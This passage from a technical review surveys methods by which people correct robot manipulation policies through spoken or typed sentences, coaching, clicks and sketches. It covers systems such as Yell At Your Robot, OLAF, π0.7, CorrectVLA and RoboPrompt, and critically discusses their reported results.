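where h_state encodes the positions of the robot and the objects, and b is a learned constant. When α is 0, the positions drop out of the calculation. One recorded example of "to the left" is then enough for every arrangement of objects, whereas a network without the gate would need several. LILAC also replaces each new phrase with the most similar one in its training data, which makes it less sensitive to wording but restricts it to corrections that someone has recorded. The whole system needed only 50 task demonstrations and less than two hours of work to collect corrections.

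In the user study, 12 university students each attempted three of five desk tasks, which ranged from throwing away crumpled paper to inserting a book into a gap with a few millimetres to spare. They also used two alternatives trained on the same demonstrations: LILA, an earlier version of the joystick system that takes a single instruction at the start, and a fully autonomous policy.

LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage. Its lead was statistically significant for grasping the object, moving it and completing the task, but not for reaching the object. Participants also rated it significantly higher on six of seven survey questions. The autonomous policy was a weak baseline, since such policies normally need far more than 50 demonstrations. The comparison with LILA is more informative, because LILA has the same shared control without the corrections.

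Some participants came to rely too much on corrections. They abandoned the joystick directions from the original instruction and did most of the task through corrections, moving along one axis at a time. Others disagreed about what "rotate" and "tilt" meant, because some described the movement from their own viewpoint and some from the robot's. LILAC also interprets each phrase on its own, so it can't act correctly on "no, the other way" or "undo that".

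### Yell At Your Robot: replacing the command

In *Yell At Your Robot*, the robot moves by itself and the instructor only speaks. The robot's high-level policy issues a new command about every four seconds, and its low-level policy carries out the command at 50 actions per second.

The high-level policy works from the current camera images and up to four earlier ones, taken a second apart. It produces an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of all the commands in its training data and issues the closest match. When the instructor steps in, the system follows this rule:

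- during a correction, action = π_L(images, instructor's sentence)
- otherwise, action = π_L(images, high-level policy's command)

The same low-level policy π_L carries out the sentence whether or not it came from a person, and it has no input indicating the source. This makes the override simple, but it also limits the instructor to movements that π_L has learned.

The system also saves the two seconds before each correction, which Sirius would have left out of training. Shi and colleagues can use this footage because they save only the images and the instructor's sentence, not the robot's movements. The images show the fault developing, which may help the high-level policy issue the correction earlier next time.

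Fine-tuning then trains the high-level policy on the original data and the corrections together. The procedure resembles HG-DAgger, except that the person provides sentences instead of robot actions. It needs little new data. After two or three rounds, the number of correction segments was 4 to 11 per cent of the number of segments in the original dataset.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on three tasks for two arms:

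- **Bag packing:** putting a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small zip-lock bag, with about two millimetres of clearance for the tape holder.
- **Trail mix:** scooping ingredients such as nuts and dried fruit into a bag.
- **Plate cleaning:** picking up a plate and a sponge and wiping 12 sticky gummy bears off the plate.

Each evaluation consisted of 20 trials and measured success at successive stages of a task. The table gives gains in percentage points over the policy before any corrections, and each range covers all the stages of that task.

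| Task | Stages | Success before corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after fine-tuning, no human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | 1, 2 and 3 items | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Trail mix | 1, 2 and 3 ingredients | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Plate cleaning | Plate and sponge ready; gummies removed | 85%, 60% | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The paper's introduction describes an improvement "from 15% to 50%" with live corrections. These figures are the smallest and largest gains at any stage, though they are easy to misread as the success rates before and after correction.

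Success on a whole task is lower than the early stages suggest. The three-item stage of bag packing measures the whole task, because it counts only if all three items stay in the bag after the robot releases it. The robot never managed this without corrections. Adding the gains to this baseline of zero gives a success rate of 25 to 50 per cent with live corrections and 20 to 45 per cent after fine-tuning. For trail mix, the same calculation gives 50 to 65 per cent with live corrections and 35 to 40 per cent after fine-tuning, up from 20 per cent. The plate-cleaning figure is the share of gummies that the robot removed, not a whole-task success rate. With 20 trials, a gain of 15 points on a task that either succeeds or fails means three more successes.

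Before fine-tuning, the high-level policy rarely issued corrections, even though the original data included many. Afterwards, it responded to the robot's mistakes with commands such as "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp, or "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag.

A fixed script of commands did up to 30 per cent worse than the original high-level policy because it couldn't react to mistakes. GPT-4V, a general vision-language model of the time, also did poorly as the high-level policy. For example, it would issue the command "lower the gripper" when the gripper was already touching the table.

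The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, which supports the idea that ordinary users could correct a robot by speaking to it. But people from the same group had also recorded the training data, so they probably knew which phrases the robot would respond to, and a newcomer might do worse.

### Why the low-level policy sets the ceiling

During live corrections, a person can replace any command from the high-level policy. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit on what a better high-level policy could achieve with the same low-level policy. In bag packing, the robot succeeded in at most half of its attempts with these corrections.

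The remaining failures come largely from the robot's movements. Even if an instructor says "rotate the right gripper clockwise" at the right moment, the tape holder may still catch on the edge of the bag. Fine-tuning can't fix this, because the low-level policy stays frozen and the saved corrections contain no robot actions for it to learn from.

Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress must come from the low-level policy, since the fine-tuned system was already close to the limit. This conclusion fits the results for bag packing and plate cleaning better than those for trail mix, where live corrections gained 30 to 45 points and fine-tuning only 15 to 20. Spilled nuts are hard to recover, but people could prevent spills by telling the robot to adjust the scoop or the bag before it poured. The high-level policy may not have learned to anticipate these spills as well as people do.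 The limit is also approximate, because people notice some faults late.

A correct instruction can also fail because the robot has already moved too far in the wrong direction. In *RoboThink*, the AI agent corrected the instruction after the robot had executed three chunks of movement towards the wrong task. One policy then completed the right task in 7 per cent of episodes. When the robot first retraced its movements, success rose to 91 per cent for that policy and 100 per cent for another. Retracing returned the arm to positions from which the policies had learned to do the task. Someone who says "no, the other cup" may therefore get a better result if the arm backs up first.

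### OLAF: from a complaint to new training data

One way to raise the limit on the robot's performance is to use the instructor's words to retrain the policy that produces its movements. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system called OLAF, which changes how the robot acts in later attempts but not in the current one.

The user watches the robot, presses a stop button when it seems unable to finish and explains what it should have done, for example "To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left." Liu and colleagues intend the system for speech, although the user in their experiments typed. OLAF then works in these steps:

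1. It selects the last moments before the stop, to allow for the user's reaction time.
2. It gives GPT-4 the positions of the robot and the object, the user's sentence and a list of simple movements, such as a small step left or a small rotation.
3. GPT-4 chooses the movement that best fits the sentence.
4. OLAF adds that movement to every action the robot took in those last moments.
5. Behaviour cloning trains the policy on the altered recordings and the original demonstrations.

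In one prompt, the robot has to grasp a nut, and the correction is "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." The gripper is at (21, 3, 90) and the nut at (−11, 13, 83), so the nut is 32 units away along the first axis, 10 along the second and 7 along the third. A step of −20 along the first axis covers 20 of those 32 units. The correction contains no numbers or directions, so GPT-4 has to work them out from the coordinates.

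OLAF is a form of DAgger in which a language model supplies the labels instead of people, who did this poorly in Laskey and colleagues' study. It also trains the policy to avoid the fault, whereas a takeover shows how to recover from it.

Liu and colleagues tested OLAF on four simulated tasks: picking up a can, threading, placing a nut on a rod and operating a coffee machine. The baseline trained on the same recordings with the robot's faulty actions left in. Detailed corrections gave a direction, such as "move to the left to grasp the cup", while short ones gave only the aim, such as "move closer to the cup".

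| Training data | Can | Threading | Nut | Coffee machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original actions | 73.6% | 53.3% | 41.0% | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4 labels, no human sentence | 81.3% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 45.3% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 labels, short corrections | 82.6% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4 labels, detailed corrections | 84.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% | 51.0% | 63.8% |

Detailed corrections raised average success by 17.8 points, but GPT-4 achieved 9.4 of those points without any words from the user. The user still had to press the stop button, which showed the system where the fault was. Short corrections added only two points to that 9.4. Much of the user's contribution was therefore the timing of the stop, and words helped most when they gave a direction.

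Spoken corrections helped less when the system could also learn from takeovers. In simulation, combining OLAF with Sirius did about one point better than Sirius alone. On a real arm, OLAF succeeded in 73.5 per cent of trials on one task and 70.6 per cent on another, compared with 35.3 and 52.9 per cent for plain behaviour cloning, which learns the mistake along with the recovery. Those runs also included takeovers. Each method had one training run and 34 trials per task.

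OLAF also needs the position of every relevant object as text. The simulator supplied exact positions, and the real robot used separate software to estimate them. A GPT-4 query took one to five seconds, which would be slow for steering an arm but matters little when the labelling happens after the attempt.

### Coaching π0.7 through a new task

By 2026, large pretrained policies could follow a much wider range of commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a VLA with about five billion parameters, which is still the newest model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence lists by name. Several researchers worked on both this model and *Yell At Your Robot*, and the two systems divide the work in a similar way. The newer model's prompt contains the overall task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the next step, such as "open the fridge door". Either a high-level policy or a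 person can supply the step.

In coaching, a person supplies the robot's whole plan, one step at a time. To have the robot cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the coach says "open the air fryer", waits while the robot does it, and then says "pick up the sweet potato". The instructor in *Yell At Your Robot*, by contrast, interrupts a robot that already has a plan.

The policy starts following each new instruction with its next chunk of actions. The system can also pass the instruction to an image generator, which takes about 1.25 seconds to produce pictures of how the scene should look once the step is complete. The policy uses these pictures as extra guidance while the robot keeps moving.

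Coached attempts then become training data. Each record contains the robot's observations, the overall task, the earlier steps and the next step the coach gave. Ai and colleagues fine-tune a copy of π0.7 to predict that next step, and the copy then replaces the coach. As in *Yell At Your Robot*, no one has to steer the arms to produce this data.

The researchers coached the robot through loading an air fryer, emptying one and toasting a bagel, tasks for which they had collected no robot demonstrations. Two earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, did very poorly because they couldn't follow the coach's instructions. Coaching worked much better with π0.7, and the generated pictures improved it further. Ai and colleagues then trained high-level policies for five new tasks, and the robot did those tasks alone about as well as it had with a live coach.

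Physical Intelligence's web announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes the air-fryer case in more detail. Given only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better with step-by-step coaching. After fine-tuning on several coached attempts, it could do the task without the coach.

In an interview in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks* (2026), Lucy Shi, first author of *Yell At Your Robot*, said that an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5 per cent of the time, and that the rate reached 95 per cent after the team spent about half an hour improving how it explained the task to the model. The paper's text does not report this rise, and the article gives no number of trials. The rise followed changes to the wording of the instructions,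 so it doesn't measure what the robot learned from coaching. If this is typical, an instructor's choice of words can greatly affect success, but few people would spend half an hour refining instructions in a kitchen.

The paper reports success rates of 60 to 80 per cent on tasks outside the robot's training, against more than 90 per cent on many familiar ones. It is also uncertain how new the air fryer was. After a long search, the company found two episodes in its own data in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with related recordings in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say for certain which tasks are new in a dataset of this size. Coaching may therefore work mainly where the robot has already learned most of the movements and needs someone to put them in order.

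## What can one written sentence fix?

Coaching worked with π0.7 because its developers had trained it to follow step-by-step instructions. Kwon and colleagues asked how much one typed sentence could fix in a policy without such training. Their system, CorrectVLA, turns the sentence into a brief adjustment to the frozen policy's movements. The adjustment can't specify which object to pick up, so its usefulness depends on how many failures come from movements that are too large or too small.

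### Four ways to fail

Kwon and colleagues tested two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They fine-tuned both models on the same 40 tasks, then ran them on 90 others with familiar scenes but new instructions. Some tasks shared an instruction, so the 90 tasks had only 74 distinct instructions. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of these and π0.5 on 60. One annotator assigned each of the 133 cases to one of four failure modes.

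| Failure mode | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | 47% | 50% | Told to take the middle bowl of a row, the robot takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image |
| Perception failure | 25% | 22% | Told to take the milk, the robot takes a can |
| Execution misalignment | 23% | 22% | The robot reaches the right object, but its grasp is too shallow or its push too weak |
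| Multi-step planning | 5% | 7% | The robot completes the first step and abandons the second |

The arm that stops two centimetres short of a cup is a case of execution misalignment. The robot has the right target and the right plan, so a small extra movement can be enough to correct it. If the robot is reaching for the wrong bowl, a downward push only makes it reach lower. A sideways push probably wouldn't help either, because the policy keeps planning from new images and would tend to steer back to the same bowl.

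These shares are rough. They count instructions, so a task that failed once weighs as much as one that always failed. The two models failed in similar proportions, but this may partly reflect the 40 training tasks they shared. The line between the first two modes depends on the instruction's wording, since a wrong object counts as a misunderstanding if the instruction identified the right one by position and as a perception failure if it named the right one directly. That rule doesn't affect the share of execution misalignment, which is the one that matters for CorrectVLA.

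### From a sentence to a push

After watching a failed attempt, a person might type "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini, a small language model, converts this into four items:

- **Axis:** z, the vertical direction
- **Sign:** −1, for down
- **Size:** "more"
- **Time window:** from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds after the start

The person never gives a distance. Each size word stands for a range, measured as a fraction of the largest step that the robot's controller allows: 0.3 to 0.5 for "slightly", 0.5 to 0.8 for "more" and 0.8 to 1.0 for "much". GPT-5 mini picks a value within the range. Suppose it picks 0.6. With the sign, this gives a weight w of −0.6, and the system adds the following push to the policy's vertical action at time t:

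δ(t) = w φ(t)

Here φ(t) is 0 at 1.0 seconds, rises to 1 and returns to 0 at 2.0 seconds. If the policy's own vertical action is −0.1 when φ reaches 1, the robot executes −0.7. The policy still controls the other directions, the rotation and the gripper. After 2.0 seconds it controls everything again, from a lower position.

A sentence with several clauses produces several pushes, and pushes along the same axis add up. Most tasks needed one or two clauses, and none needed more than five. If the corrected attempt still failed, the person could revise the sentence.

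The push only has to bring the robot to a position from which the policy can finish the task. When π0.5 had to put a black bowl in the top drawer, it got stuck at the drawer until the time limit of 13.3 seconds. A downward push during the first half-second prevented this, and the policy then completed the task. The same correction recovered nine of ten failed attempts at this task, all of which had failed in much the same way. Recovery was lowest for closing the top drawer, because the robot failed differently each time and a push of fixed size and timing can't adapt to that.

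### When a correction breaks more than it repairs

If the system applies a correction to every attempt, it also changes attempts that would have succeeded. Kwon and colleagues write the resulting change in the success rate as

Δ = pρ − (1 − p)β

Here p is the policy's failure rate without the correction. The correction recovers a share ρ of the attempts that would have failed and breaks a share β of those that would have succeeded.

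They tested this on a task in which π0.5 puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. Without help, the policy succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts. The correction was a small push forward and down between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds. It recovered 5 of the 9 failures but lost 8 of the 41 successes:

Δ = (9/50 × 5/9) − (41/50 × 8/41) = 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06

Successes fell from 41 to 38. The correction recovered more than half of the failures and broke fewer than a fifth of the successes, but there were far more successes than failures without it. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, rearrange the same formula into a break-even rule: a correction helps only if ρ/β is greater than the ratio of successes to failures without it. For the microwave, ρ/β is about 2.8, well below the required 41/9, or about 4.6.

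A net loss of three is weak evidence of harm. The correction made 8 outcomes worse and 5 better, and 13 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than half the time. The case still shows that counting only recoveries is misleading. If the same correction were applied only to the nine failed attempts, it would appear to raise the number of successes from 41 to 46.

Corrections learned by a neural network follow a similar pattern and are safest on tasks that the robot nearly always fails. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the network to adjust the actions of a frozen OpenVLA-OFT policy. On nine tasks that the policy solved at most 7 per cent of the time, the adjustments raised the success rate by 31 to 42 percentage points and turned success into failure in at most 2 per cent of attempts. On five tasks that it already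 solved at least half the time, two versions raised the success rate by 15 to 18 points, and the third lowered it by 2.

Huang and colleagues also replaced each network's adjustments with a fixed average. This made little difference to one version, but the other two lost 12 and 18 points. A fixed adjustment can thus provide part of the benefit, but adjustments that respond to the current scene can provide considerably more.

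### Results in simulation and on a real arm

In their main simulation tests with π0.5, Kwon and colleagues applied corrections only when retrying failed attempts. On the 40 familiar tasks, CorrectVLA recovered 65 of 139 failures, raising success from 93.1 to 96.3 per cent. On the 90 unfamiliar tasks, it recovered 33 of 328, raising success from 27.1 to 34.4 per cent.

Most of the failures on unfamiliar tasks were kinds that a push can't fix. Only 64 of the 328 came from the 13 instructions that the annotator had labelled as execution misalignment, and the 33 recoveries were about half of these. The researchers had written corrections for only 4 of the 13 instructions, so writing corrections for the others might have recovered more failures.

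They then tested a real xArm7 robot arm, which had succeeded in 95 per cent of pick-and-place attempts before they moved its base. After the move, they ran three sets of ten trials for each condition in the table, with and without correction.

| Task after the move | Successes without correction | Successes with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object, first condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
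| Pick and place, familiar object, second condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The pick-and-place failures were all missed grasps, and nearly all came in sets where the robot succeeded at most twice in ten trials. One sentence was enough for each of these sets. The system applied the sentence in all ten trials, so the results include any failures it caused in trials that would otherwise have succeeded, although there were few such trials.

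The robot had scored 92.5 per cent on shirt folding before the move. Afterwards, it completed at most one step of either longer task, and a push couldn't supply the missing steps. The four failure modes predict this result, though two tasks are a small test.

The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves and ran no user study. They knew how the system interpreted "slightly" and "more", but someone new to it might choose the wrong size or time window.

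### Would a second attempt have worked anyway?

A robot can fail once and succeed on the next attempt without any correction, because policies such as π0.5 choose their actions partly at random. To measure what a correction adds, researchers need a control called a plain retry, which repeats the failed attempt without the correction. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this control.

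Sheng and colleagues show how much it can matter. They also used a frozen π0.5, on four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. When the arm stalled, a small network trained on successful rescues took over for 40 steps. They ran each starting scene without this corrector, with it, and then without it again.

The corrector helped on only one task, striking a block with a hammer. It succeeded in 63.5 per cent of the cases where the first run had failed, but a plain retry succeeded in 43.2 per cent of them, so about two-thirds of the corrector's apparent rescues would have happened anyway. Some runs also failed by chance after a first success. A plain retry failed in 36.8 per cent of the cases where the first run had succeeded, compared with 29.1 per cent for the corrector. Overall, the corrector raised success by 13.5 percentage points. Sheng and colleagues calculate that a system that detected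 every failure, reset the scene and tried again would gain about 20 points.

CorrectVLA's simulation results come from this kind of retry after failure, so some of its 65 and 33 recoveries may be luck. Some of the eight lost microwave successes may also be bad luck. It is hard to estimate the role of luck from other studies, because Sheng and colleagues used the same policy on different tasks and Huang and colleagues used LIBERO tasks with a different policy. When Huang and colleagues repeated uncorrected attempts, only 2.0 per cent of all attempts changed from success to failure.

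This objection applies much less to the real-robot results. In the sets that needed correction, repetition alone produced at most two successes in ten uncorrected trials. With correction, the same sets reached between seven and ten successes in ten.

Simple alternatives also need testing. In their hammer task, Sheng and colleagues found that a script that moved the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier raised success by about 15 points. They detected no difference between this script and the trained corrector. Pausing the arm or making one fixed movement changed success by less than two points. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare their sentences with a constant offset, so it's uncertain how much the exact wording and timing contributed.

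### Could a model write the sentence?

Kwon and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini the failure videos and asked it to write corrections in the same format. It recovered no failures in up to ten attempts. The researchers suggest that the person contributed a sense of how large the miss was and when it happened. Luck may also have played only a small part in the simulation, since ten attempts should have produced some recoveries by chance, unless the model's corrections made things worse.

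This was a small model with a simple prompt, and stronger models do much better at controlling robots. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models chose a simulated robot's movements directly. GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.48 per cent success over 42 tasks, compared with 0.88 per cent for GPT-5.5. Astra still made errors in lift height, approach angle and the timing of corrections. Kwon and colleagues cite these errors as a reason to doubt that a stronger model would be enough.

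Astra did well as a supervisor when it could see the results of its corrections. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team had it review each movement that π0.5 proposed. Astra either let part of the movement run or replaced it with a correction of up to five steps, then looked at new images. The pair succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48 per cent), compared with 15.67 per cent for π0.5 alone in published results adjusted to the same mix of tasks. Astra supplied 14.4 per cent of the steps. It did not have to estimate the size and timing of a push for a whole attempt in advance, as CorrectVLA requires. However, the 50 attempts used 624.8 million tokens, the units of text and image data that a model processes.

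General-purpose models are also improving quickly. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on real robot arms and found that the best scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. GPT-5 mini's failure is therefore a poor guide to what current models could do.

### Sentences that change the goal

More than 70 per cent of the failing instructions in Kwon and colleagues' study needed a different target or plan. One option is to reword the instruction, but a frozen VLA can respond to similar wordings in very different ways. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a model that rewrites instructions while the robot works. Rewriting helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In simulation, success rose from 70.9 to 76.0 per cent when the system rewrote instructions only where it predicted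 an improvement.

A sentence can express more when the robot uses a motion planner, a program that searches for the movement with the lowest total cost. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022), the sentence adds a term to that cost:

C = C_task + C_base + C_language

The task term measures the distance to the goal, and the base term penalises collisions and movements beyond the joints' limits. The language term comes from a network that uses the sentence and an overhead image to assign a cost to every position. "Stay away from the bottle" gives positions near the bottle a high cost, and this constraint remains in force. "Go to the left of the bottle" sets an intermediate goal, so the system switches off the original goal until the arm gets there.

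Such a detour can free an arm that is stuck behind an obstacle. Sharma and colleagues' planner failed on 6.4 per cent of simulated problems. It solved 81 per cent of these after one written sentence and 93 per cent after a second. The arm only had to reach a position, without grasping anything.

The network often got the goal wrong when it had only the sentence to go on. It succeeded with 95 per cent of "stay away" instructions, but only 45 per cent of "left of" and 20 per cent of "behind". If the scene contained two objects of the same type, it drew paths to both. A cost function can represent "the middle bowl", but the system still has to identify which bowl that is.

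Language models now let people make this kind of correction in everyday words. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), a passenger in a simulated car can say "I am feeling dizzy", and a language model proposes a change to how heavily the planner penalises hard braking or sharp steering. The model describes the change in plain language, and the planner applies it only if the passenger agrees. The model can't alter the very large penalty for a likely collision. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses language and camera images to mark areas that a robot must avoid, such as a coffee spill.

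A VLA has no such cost function to edit, but software can add one from outside. In *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model writes a formula that scores proposed movements against an instruction and the current scene. The frozen policy turns random noise into a movement over several steps, and VLS shifts each step towards a higher score. It can therefore direct the robot to a different object, which CorrectVLA can't do. On one simulated benchmark, VLS beat earlier steering methods by up to 31 percentage points in success rate. On another, it raised the success rate of frozen VLAs by up to 13 points. However, Kwon and colleagues point out that this kind of steering only selects or reshapes movements that the policy could already produce, whereas a push can take the arm beyond them.

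## How do drawings, pointing and augmented-reality displays carry a correction?

When an instructor refers to "the middle bowl", the robot has to work out which bowl that is, and both VLAs and motion planners often get this wrong. Clicking on the bowl in the robot's camera image removes that step. On the same image, the instructor can draw a line to show a path or an arrow to show a direction.

Giving a robot just a target position can improve its performance a lot. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen π0.5 policy on a real arm, where it often took the nearest object instead of the one in the instruction. The policy scored 32 per cent by itself and 79 per cent when steered with a target position, with partial successes counting half. The targets came from clicks, direction keys or a vision-language model, so the gain isn't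 due to clicks alone.

### What a flat mark leaves out

An image has two dimensions and the robot moves in three. In the standard model of a camera, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears at horizontal position

u = f X / Z

where f is the focal length. Doubling both X and Z gives the same u, so a mark could refer to any point along a line running out from the camera. If the camera looks along the direction of the arm's reach, the two-centimetre gap in front of the cup hardly shows in the image, and a drawing can't express it well.

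A depth camera helps when the instructor clicks on an object, because it measures the distance to the surface at the clicked pixel. It helps less when the instructor draws a path through empty air, because it may measure the distance to the table or wall behind the path instead.

In *L2D2*, Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues (2025) let people teach a robot by drawing whole movements on a tablet. They point out that a drawing lacks depth and doesn't show how the robot's actions change the scene, since a block in a picture stays where it is when the gripper reaches it. Users therefore also mark where the gripper should rotate, open or close, and give a few physical demonstrations to supply the remaining information. A plain line also doesn't show force, speed or the reason for a movement. A detour around a laptop could mean that the robot should keep drinks away from electronics, or only that it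 should go that way this time.

The policy also has to respond to the mark. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) added visual cues to the camera images of seven VLAs and told them to follow the cue, without naming the task. The best model completed 61.2 per cent of the tasks, although all seven completed more than 95 per cent from ordinary instructions. With simple geometric marks, the best result was 52.6 per cent. When the instruction gave one task and the cue another, no model completed the task shown by the cue. Circling a different cup while the old instruction still stands may therefore have no effect. For this reason, most systems translate the mark into movement outside the policy, or train a policy to use marks.

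### RoboPrompt: from a rough mark to a fine movement

In *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the instructor can click a point, draw a trace or give a coarse direction. A separate small model turns this input into a draft movement, which the existing policy then refines. The policy needs no fine-tuning to accept these inputs.

The small model has 0.77 billion parameters and was trained on 500 recordings of the robot moving about without a set task. Nobody had to draw on these recordings, because software projected the gripper's subsequent movement onto the image at each moment. The end of the movement became a point, the whole movement became a trace, and its total displacement became a direction written as text. Training also shifted and rescaled the marks at random, because people draw imprecisely.

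The second stage works with policies that turn random noise into a movement step by step. RoboPrompt adds some noise to the draft a and lets the policy remove it:

z = (1 − γ)a + γε

Here ε is random noise and γ sets how much control the policy has. When γ is 0, the robot executes the draft unchanged. When γ is 1, none of the draft remains, so the policy acts as it would alone.

A drawn line usually covers more movement than one chunk of actions, so γ rises from chunk to chunk. If γ went from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for example, the robot would follow the line closely at first and return to the policy's behaviour by the fifth chunk. The robot thus follows the instructor's line to bring the bread to the toaster, then uses the policy to insert it.

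Zou and colleagues found that adjusting γ alone gives uneven control, because even a few noise-removal steps can pull the movement far from the draft. They therefore run the policy's steps backwards from the draft to find noise that would have led to it. Mixing that noise with fresh random noise makes the handover from instructor to policy much smoother.

In tests of the system, a robot picked up bread and put it in a pot or in the left or right slot of a toaster. The training demonstrations used the same instruction for all three targets, so only the instructor's marks indicated which one to use. The table separately lists prompt alignment, the share of interventions after which the robot moved as the mark indicated, and task progress, which measures how much of the job it completed. FastWAM is a policy built on a video model, and Diffusion Policy is a smaller policy trained for particular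 tasks.

| Policy | Prompt alignment | Task progress without steering | Task progress with steering, by target | Average interventions, by target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.4% | 59.6% | 72.4% to 89.8% | 2.35 to 2.95 |
| Diffusion Policy | 97.1% | 46.5% | 58.0% to 71.3% | 3.45 to 4.80 |
| FastWAM | 100% | 46.2% | 52.3% to 62.3% | 2.65 to 3.15 |

FastWAM followed every mark but made the least progress. Alignment measures only whether the robot did what the mark specified, so a robot can carry the bread exactly along the line and then hold it at the wrong angle for the slot. High alignment shows that the instructor can direct the arm, but the result also depends on how well the policy grasps, turns and releases.

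Steered attempts can also become training data. After two or three rounds of DAgger-style training on three tasks, π0.5's average success rate rose by 15.5 per cent and interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60. Zou and colleagues kept only successful attempts that resembled expert demonstrations and didn't take too long. Training on an unfiltered selection of successes gave worse results and jerkier movements.

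### Following the mark or staying within the policy's skills

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, dispense with the separate draft and search among the movements that the frozen policy can already produce. For a clicked point z, they score a movement of T steps by its average distance from the point:

ξ = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t − z‖

where s_t is the gripper's position at step t. For a sketch, the score compares each step with the matching point on the drawn path.

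The simplest way to use the score is to generate a batch of movements and execute the one with the lowest score. This keeps the robot's movements close to those it was trained on, but it fails if no movement in the batch goes where the instructor wants. This happened in one of Gökmen and colleagues' scenes, where π0.5 reached for the wrong object from all 32 random starting points they tried.

Other methods reshape the movement as the policy generates it. Guided diffusion adds a pull towards the mark at each noise-removal step. If the pull is too strong, the result may fit the drawing but no longer resemble anything the policy learned. Stochastic sampling, which Wang and colleagues recommend, repeats the update several times at each noise level. It thereby approximates sampling in proportion to

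p(τ) × e^(−ξ(τ, z))

where p(τ) is the policy's own probability of movement τ. The product is high only for movements that are both likely under the policy and close to the mark. In a simulated maze, some sketches ran through walls. Stochastic sampling stayed close to these sketches but collided in only 1 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for guided diffusion.

Users tried to switch a real robot arm in a toy kitchen from one skill to another, such as from the microwave to the sink. The table also includes a physical correction, in which the user pushed the arm and the policy continued from there.

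| Method | Did the intended task | Executed validly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Click, guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Click, stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Push on the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm conveyed the person's intention most reliably, but the robot completed the task least often this way because the push often left it in a position from which the policy failed. In a full takeover, by contrast, the person stays in control until the robot has recovered.

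Switching guidance off partway through can partly resolve the conflict. Wang and colleagues had users draw three-dimensional paths in virtual reality for a simulated block-stacking task. With guidance throughout, the robot went for the intended block 86 per cent of the time but succeeded in only 15 per cent of attempts. When the guidance stopped halfway through noise removal, the robot went for the intended block 83 per cent of the time and succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts. The early steps determine which block the robot reaches for, so the sketch could still guide that choice. The policy then worked out the details of a workable movement in the later steps. RoboPrompt applies a similar idea across successive chunks. FlowCorrect, another method, takes nudges through a headset.

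Zou and colleagues, like Kwon and colleagues, object that steering can only draw on the policy's own movements, while recovering from a failure may need others. A mathematical result from Gökmen and colleagues supports this objection. Their method adds a small learned push at every noise-removal step, and they show that steering of this kind multiplies the policy's probability of each movement by a finite factor, so a movement with zero probability stays at zero. RoboPrompt can introduce movements outside the policy's own because its draft comes from another model, but the policy may then be unable to continue from where the draft leads.

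Gökmen and colleagues also tested a controller that moved the gripper straight towards the target and returned control to the policy once the gripper was within eight centimetres of it. On 62 simulated tasks that π0.5 rarely solved, this controller raised success from 5.3 to 16.7 per cent, while steering raised it to 20.6 per cent. On a broader benchmark, steering raised success from 58.9 to 63.8 per cent, but the controller lowered it to 36.6 per cent because it ignored obstacles and what the policy had learned about approaching objects.

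Steering towards a correct target lowered success where the policy was already doing well. When only the wording of the instruction changed, the policy succeeded 96.4 per cent of the time without steering and 84.1 per cent with it. An instructor who marks the image only after seeing a fault should avoid much of this loss. But these simulations used exact object positions, and a hurried click would be less accurate.

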